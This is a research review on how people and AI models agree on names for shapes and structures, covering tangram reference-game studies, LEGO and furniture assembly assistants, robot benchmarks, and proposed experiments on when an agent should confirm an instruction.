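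If people only attached labels to items, a model could learn each label as it came up, and differences in perception would matter less. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested whether human partners agree on something broader than labels, using 151 pairs. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, five of which came up as targets in every block. Afterwards, they described the original 20 again without discussing them. Nearly all the tangrams came in groups of three that looked alike, such as three walking figures, and only one from each group appeared in the game.

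After the game, partners' descriptions of figures they had never discussed were more alike than before. If two people had agreed to call one figure "man", for example, they became more likely to see a man in a similar one. The more a new figure looked like one the pair had discussed, the closer each person's description stayed to the terms from the game. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that partners align their concepts as well as their labels.

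The effect was small, an increase of about 0.03 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. Conventions may not explain all of it, because people wrote the first set of descriptions alone and the second for a partner whose style they had got to know, which could make the descriptions more alike in general. If conventions were the cause, the increase should be larger for figures that resembled the repeated targets than for those that resembled targets used only once. The estimated increase was larger for those figures, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Another statistical test in the paper supported a difference.

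The study included no models, so it provides only indirect evidence about the perception explanation. If people's terms reflect a shared way of seeing, a model could learn that "man" goes with one figure and still not know which other figures its partner would call a man. The brevity explanation doesn't apply to figures the partners never discussed, and the grounding explanation barely applies, since nobody could ask or answer questions about them.

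The evidence strongly supports the brevity explanation for why models write so much, but offers little support for it as the reason mixed pairs make mistakes. The evidence on mistakes differs by task. Poor grounding and a poor record of earlier rounds better explain the mistakes with baskets, since people understood the model's first descriptions. Perception seems more important for tangrams, which people see as figures and GPT-5 described as shapes. Both problems could easily occur in the same pair.

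### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations in one experiment by varying message length, opportunities for repair and how similarly the partners see the items. They would first ask people and a current model to separately describe a large set of tangrams, which could come from the collection of more than 1,000 that Ji and colleagues used. Half the tangrams in the game would be ones that people and the model described alike, and the other half ones they described differently. People should agree with each other about equally well on both halves to keep the comparison fair.

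Human, AI and mixed pairs would then play with the same limit on message length. The limit would start high and tighten for a figure only after the matcher had chosen it correctly, so nobody would have to be brief before their partner was ready. Only half the pairs could ask and answer questions. Every model would run with reasoning turned on and receive a full record of earlier pictures and results.

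| If the main cause is | Mixed pairs should |
|---|---|
| No pressure to be brief | do as well as human pairs on all the figures |
| Poor grounding | fall behind on both kinds of figure, mostly after a misunderstanding, and gain less than human pairs from being able to ask questions |
| Different perception | fall behind mainly on the figures that people and the model described differently, whether or not they can ask questions |

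Researchers could check the result by giving a new person and a model recordings of games between two people. At each turn, both would see the same earlier conversation and pictures and choose a figure. Neither could ask questions, so a difference between them could not come from how well they clear up misunderstandings. In the 2025 overhearing study by Wang and colleagues, models were much less accurate than human overhearers had been in an earlier experiment, but the two groups were given different conversations.

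At the end, the pairs could describe similar figures that they had not discussed, as in the study by Ji and colleagues. Suppose a person and a model have agreed to call one tangram "the dancer". If both then describe a similar tangram as a dancer, they probably share more than a label. If the person describes a dancer but the model describes a triangle on a stick, the model has only learned what to call one picture.

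## Whether the findings hold for robots and wearable assistants

Maeda and colleagues end their study of LEGO builders with four pieces of advice for designers of assembly agents. The agent should learn a user's terms for chunks of the work as they come up. When it gives instructions, it should gradually switch to naming the whole structure first. It should adapt its mix of speech and gesture to the user. It should also use both words and gestures to convey information when something has changed since last time, a convention has changed, or uncertainty is high.

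This advice is based on what human Instructors did, and the study did not test whether a machine that did the same would be easier to work with. For example, Instructors moved the tower's name to the start of the message while Builders were getting faster, but every pair was also getting more practice. Researchers could test whether the order helps by giving two groups of Builders the same messages, with the name at the start for one group and at the end for the other. Instructors also increasingly gave a tower's position in both speech and gesture, but the study doesn't show that Builders misplaced fewer towers because of it.

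The task was also simple. The three towers were small, the session lasted about an hour, and nobody changed roles. The Instructor had to wait for a photograph to see the work. Maeda and colleagues think this delay may have made their pairs adapt less than people who work side by side. They suggest trying furniture assembly next, because the parts vary more in shape and in how they fit together.

The results probably apply more directly to headsets than to robots. An assistant in a pair of glasses could show its wearer the same kind of virtual hands that the Builders saw, but a robot has to gesture with its own body. Instructors used both hands for 36 of their 78 gestures for whole towers, and a robot with one arm and a gripper couldn't copy those. It could trace a tower's outline in the air instead.

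### What partners learn from seeing the work

An Instructor who can see the work can object as soon as the Builder reaches for the wrong block.

In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004) compared pairs who built a puzzle together with no shared view of it, a shared view that updated immediately, or one that updated after a delay. Seeing the same workspace changed how the partners talked and reduced their overall effort. In another 2004 paper, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell analysed the sequence of what partners said and did, and found that pairs with a shared workspace were less likely to confirm their actions in words, because they could rely on what they saw.

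A camera doesn't always provide this benefit. Poelitz and colleagues review earlier experiments in which one person helped another repair a bicycle. Pairs in the same place finished about 25% faster than pairs working remotely, but adding video to an audio link did not significantly improve performance. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that seeing the work area is often more useful than seeing the partner's face.

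The partners' viewpoints matter too. In *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) reported two experiments, one on delayed views and one on rotated views. They found that a shared view helps in two separate ways: it shows the progress of the work, and it helps partners establish what they mean. Partners who see the work from different angles may get only the first benefit. For example, a robot across the table could see that two blocks are in place but misunderstand "the one on the left". A headset camera largely avoids this problem because it faces the same way as the wearer.

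Delay could be a problem for both robots and wearable assistants, since current models may need several seconds to interpret an image. Maeda and colleagues cite evidence that immediate feedback helps partners establish understanding, including a 2006 study of delayed visual feedback by Gergle, Kraut and Fussell. They also cite evidence that people adapt their language less when feedback is delayed.

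In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study with GPT-4.1, the shared view did not significantly change the total number of words (p = .65). The Helper received a snapshot only when the Worker sent a message, so it couldn't catch a wrong move as it happened. A continuous view might have replaced more of the talk, as it did when both partners were people.

### Building a named structure in a new position

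A builder who knows what "the C" means still has to work out how to build it each time its position or orientation changes. To build a U from a base block and two upright blocks, for example, a robot would place the base first and then put the uprights on it. To build the same shape upside down, it would have to place the uprights first and then lay the base across them. If it had stored "the U" as a fixed list of steps, it would try to place the base first, with nothing underneath it.

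The robot should therefore store how the parts fit together and replan the steps for each new position. It also has to check that its arm can reach past anything already on the table, and that the uprights will stay standing while it fetches the last block. People may do all this without noticing, so an Instructor might not realise that "the same again, but flipped" gives the robot a new planning problem.

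The robot already knows the tower's shape, but the orientation may change the whole plan. If the partner says "upside down" and also turns a hand over, the robot is less likely to plan for the wrong orientation, which is a practical reason to follow the advice about redundancy.

### When an agent should confirm what it heard

A misunderstood name can cost much more time than the name saves. As an illustration, suppose that a short instruction saves 20 seconds compared with a full description. If the robot misunderstands it, the pair lose 120 seconds while they take the tower apart, explain it again and rebuild it. If the chance of a misunderstanding is q, the average gain in seconds is

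20 − 120q

The gain is positive only when q is below 1/6, so the short instruction is worth using only if the robot understands it more than 83% of the time.

The robot can also check before it acts. Suppose it takes five seconds to ask "the tall one?" and get an answer, and the answer always reveals a misunderstanding. The partner then has to give the full description after all, which uses up the 20 seconds saved. The average gain is now

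20 − 5 − 20q

The robot should act immediately if it is more than 95% sure (q below 5%), ask for confirmation if it is between 25% and 95% sure (q between 5% and 75%), and otherwise ask for the full description. The table shows how these limits change with how serious a mistake would be.

| Cost of a misunderstanding | Confirm when the robot is | Act immediately when it is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 25% to 50% sure | more than 50% sure |
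| 120 seconds | 25% to 95% sure | more than 95% sure |
| 20 minutes | 25% to 99.6% sure | more than 99.6% sure |

These limits also suggest how long the robot should keep asking. In the simplified calculation for Maeda and colleagues' agents, the Builder's confidence in a name rises from 20% to 63%, 92%, 98.7% and 99.8% over four successes. If a mistake wastes two minutes, the robot should ask for a full description the first time, confirm the next two times, and then act without asking. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes, the robot needs only one extra confirmation.

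The calculation assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate and that the job stays the same. If a second C-shaped tower appears, the robot should start confirming again. People may also say "yes" without thinking. Where a mistake could injure someone, the designer should not set the limit by counting seconds.

A robot may be able to confirm what its partner means without asking a question. It could reach slowly towards the first block and give its partner a chance to object, which might take only a second of the partner's attention. This works only if the possible meanings lead to different first moves. In the online experiment, the L and the C share a corner, so a robot that started there would not show which tower it was building. It should start with a block that only one of the towers has, if the tower will stand when built in that order, or ask in words.

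### How well current models can do the assembly

A robot may be unable to do the work even if it understands its partner perfectly. *JARVIS* (2026) tests how well AI models can control a robot that builds LEGO structures from manuals that contain only pictures. The researchers prepared 236,679 tasks and chose 50 for testing, with a simulated robot arm and bricks. In each task, a model looked at the manual and an overhead view of the scene, then wrote code to move the arm. It could check the result and try again.

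Each task was scored out of 100 for how accurately the robot placed the bricks and how many ended up near their targets, with a small penalty for taking too long. The best of the nine models, DeepSeek-V4.1, averaged only 17.39, even though part of the scoring was lenient. A brick counted as completed if it was within five centimetres of its target, which is more than the length of an ordinary eight-stud LEGO brick.

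Scores fell as the number of bricks to add increased. The table shows the average scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1.

| Bricks already in the structure | 1–2 bricks to add | 3–5 bricks to add | 6 or more to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 40.0 | 18.3 | no tasks |
| 30–78 | 30.1 | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| 79 or more | 16.6 | 13.1 | 4.4 |

Each tower in Maeda and colleagues' study has three blocks, so the score of 18.3 is the closest comparison. Building on an empty grid should be easier than adding to an existing structure, but these models would probably still make many mistakes. Several of the nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

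Some of the difficulty was in reading the manuals, before the robot moved. In a separate test of this skill, the best model correctly identified only 25.1% of the required steps. The models were also poor at correcting errors. Across 25 tasks that the researchers deliberately disturbed, attempts to recover improved eight tasks and raised the average score only from 54.73 to 55.14.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by giving the model tested routines for grasping and placing bricks. The nine models scored an average of 14.71 with these routines, compared with 7.88 with general commands for moving the arm. A robot that had successfully built "the C" could perhaps save its work as another tested routine, so that it could reliably build the tower again when its partner used that name. The routine would still have to adapt to new positions.

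Clumsiness also makes it harder for partners to agree on names. When a person builds the wrong tower from toy blocks, the Instructor can usually assume a misunderstanding, but a robot may know what "the C" means and still drop a block. Suppose an Instructor is 80% sure that the robot knows the name, and expects it to build the right tower 70% of the time if it does and never if it doesn't. After one failed tower, the Instructor should still be about 55% sure that the robot knows the name. An Instructor who doesn't consider that the robot may have dropped a block may give up on a name it understood. To prevent this, the robot could state which tower it was trying to build.

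### Guiding a person through furniture assembly

A wearable assistant can leave the building to a person, but it has to follow what the person is doing. Zahid, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *PROCAGENT*, describe an assistant that guides people through furniture assembly with a fixed camera, a microphone and a speaker. It runs on a small computer in the room, so the video never has to leave the home. The parts of the system work as follows:

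1. A small image-recognition model watches the video continuously and guesses which step the person is doing.
2. A chart of the task shows which steps are possible next. For a coffee table, the person must attach all four legs before turning it over.
3. If the guess would move the task forward, a larger vision-language model checks it against several frames of the video.
4. If the person really seems to be doing a step out of order, a language model asks them to confirm before it suggests a correction.

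To collect realistic questions, the researchers had four people assemble a coffee table while a human operator gave scripted answers in the system's place. Of the 53 questions participants asked, 22 were about what to do next, 16 about whether they were doing a step correctly, and 15 about how far they had got. An assistant can answer many of these from its record of the work, but it usually has to look to tell whether a table leg is straight. ProcAgent took about two seconds to answer from text alone and about eight seconds when it had to look.

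Zahid and colleagues tested the system on 15 videos of people assembling three kinds of IKEA furniture. It correctly judged whether a step was allowed at that point 39.4% of the time without confirmation from the user, and 72.8% of the time with it. No other component made nearly as much difference. The system was much better at recognising the current step, with an accuracy of about 84% to 88% in most versions, so recognising a step was not enough to tell whether it was in the right order.

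This supports asking the user, but a program simulated the user. The program answered only when the system had made a mistake about the order of steps, so it never handled an unnecessary question. Real people would probably help less. The people in the videos also made no ordering errors, so the test measured how well the system recovered from its own mistakes, not whether it could catch a person's.

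How long a question takes also affects when the robot should ask it. In the earlier illustration, a confirmation took five seconds. If it took eight, the robot should confirm when it is between 40% and 92% sure, and act immediately above that. Zahid and colleagues add that when people use an assistant by choice, interrupting them wrongly is often worse than missing a mistake. That may be true for a table leg the user can unscrew, but it would be a poor rule for a saw, because a cut can't be undone.

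Ten people then used ProcAgent to assemble a coffee table without a manual. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and ended with a survey. All ten rated its feedback clear and its instructions easy to act on, and most felt comfortable about privacy when using it. The study had no comparison group and did not report how quickly or accurately people built the table.

ProcAgent also has two limits that matter for conventions. First, a user's answers update its record of progress but never change its chart of the task, so if someone has a good reason to do two steps in a different order, the system will question them every time. Second, it assumes that people do one step at a time, and the researchers left out videos of people doing several at once. A system that tracks single steps may become less accurate when people begin to work in chunks, as many of the LEGO Builders did.

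Neither JARVIS nor ProcAgent measures how the same person and machine change over repeated sessions. JARVIS has no human partner, and each participant in the ProcAgent study had only one session. Maeda and colleagues noted in 2026 that there had been little research on conventions involving speech and gesture in multi-step physical tasks.

### A test over several sessions

To settle the question, researchers would need to have people work with a real robot repeatedly. Each person could come in once a week for five weeks to build furniture in which a few parts of the structure recur. The person would give the instructions for half of each session and the robot for the other half. Pairs of people doing the same work would show how much improvement is possible.

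The researchers could compare three versions of the robot that have the same building skills. The first would remember each partner's terms from week to week. The second would learn terms during a session but forget them before the next. The third would use a fixed list of names chosen by the researchers. People would get equal practice with all three, so if the first robot did better than the second, the likely reason would be that it remembered people's terms.

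The parts would have new positions and orientations every week. In the third week, the furniture would include a larger copy of a familiar part, so a person who had been saying "the bracket" would have to say which one. If they forget, the robot should ask. In the fourth week, half the people would switch to a robot that had worked with somebody else. If the terms are specific to each pair, misunderstandings and instruction length should increase after the switch and then decline. In the fifth week, these people would return to their first robot to test whether both partners still remembered their old terms.

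The researchers should count errors and the time spent repairing them, as well as words and gestures. A robot that halves the instructions a person has to give may not save any time if it builds the wrong thing twice an hour. The robot would record what it intended to build before it moved, so that the researchers could tell misunderstandings from dropped parts. The task must also be hard enough that some errors still occur in the later sessions. Towers as easy as those in the LEGO study would produce too few failures by then to compare.

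The main measure should be the total time needed to finish the work correctly, including questions and repairs. If the robot that remembers terms is clearly faster by the fifth week, designers have a good reason to store them. If people can reteach their terms in a few minutes, the robot that forgets might do just as well, and designers could avoid keeping a permanent record of how each person talks.

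In a similar test with a headset, the person would build while the assistant gives instructions. The researchers would also need to check whether the assistant can still track the work once the person starts assembling whole chunks.
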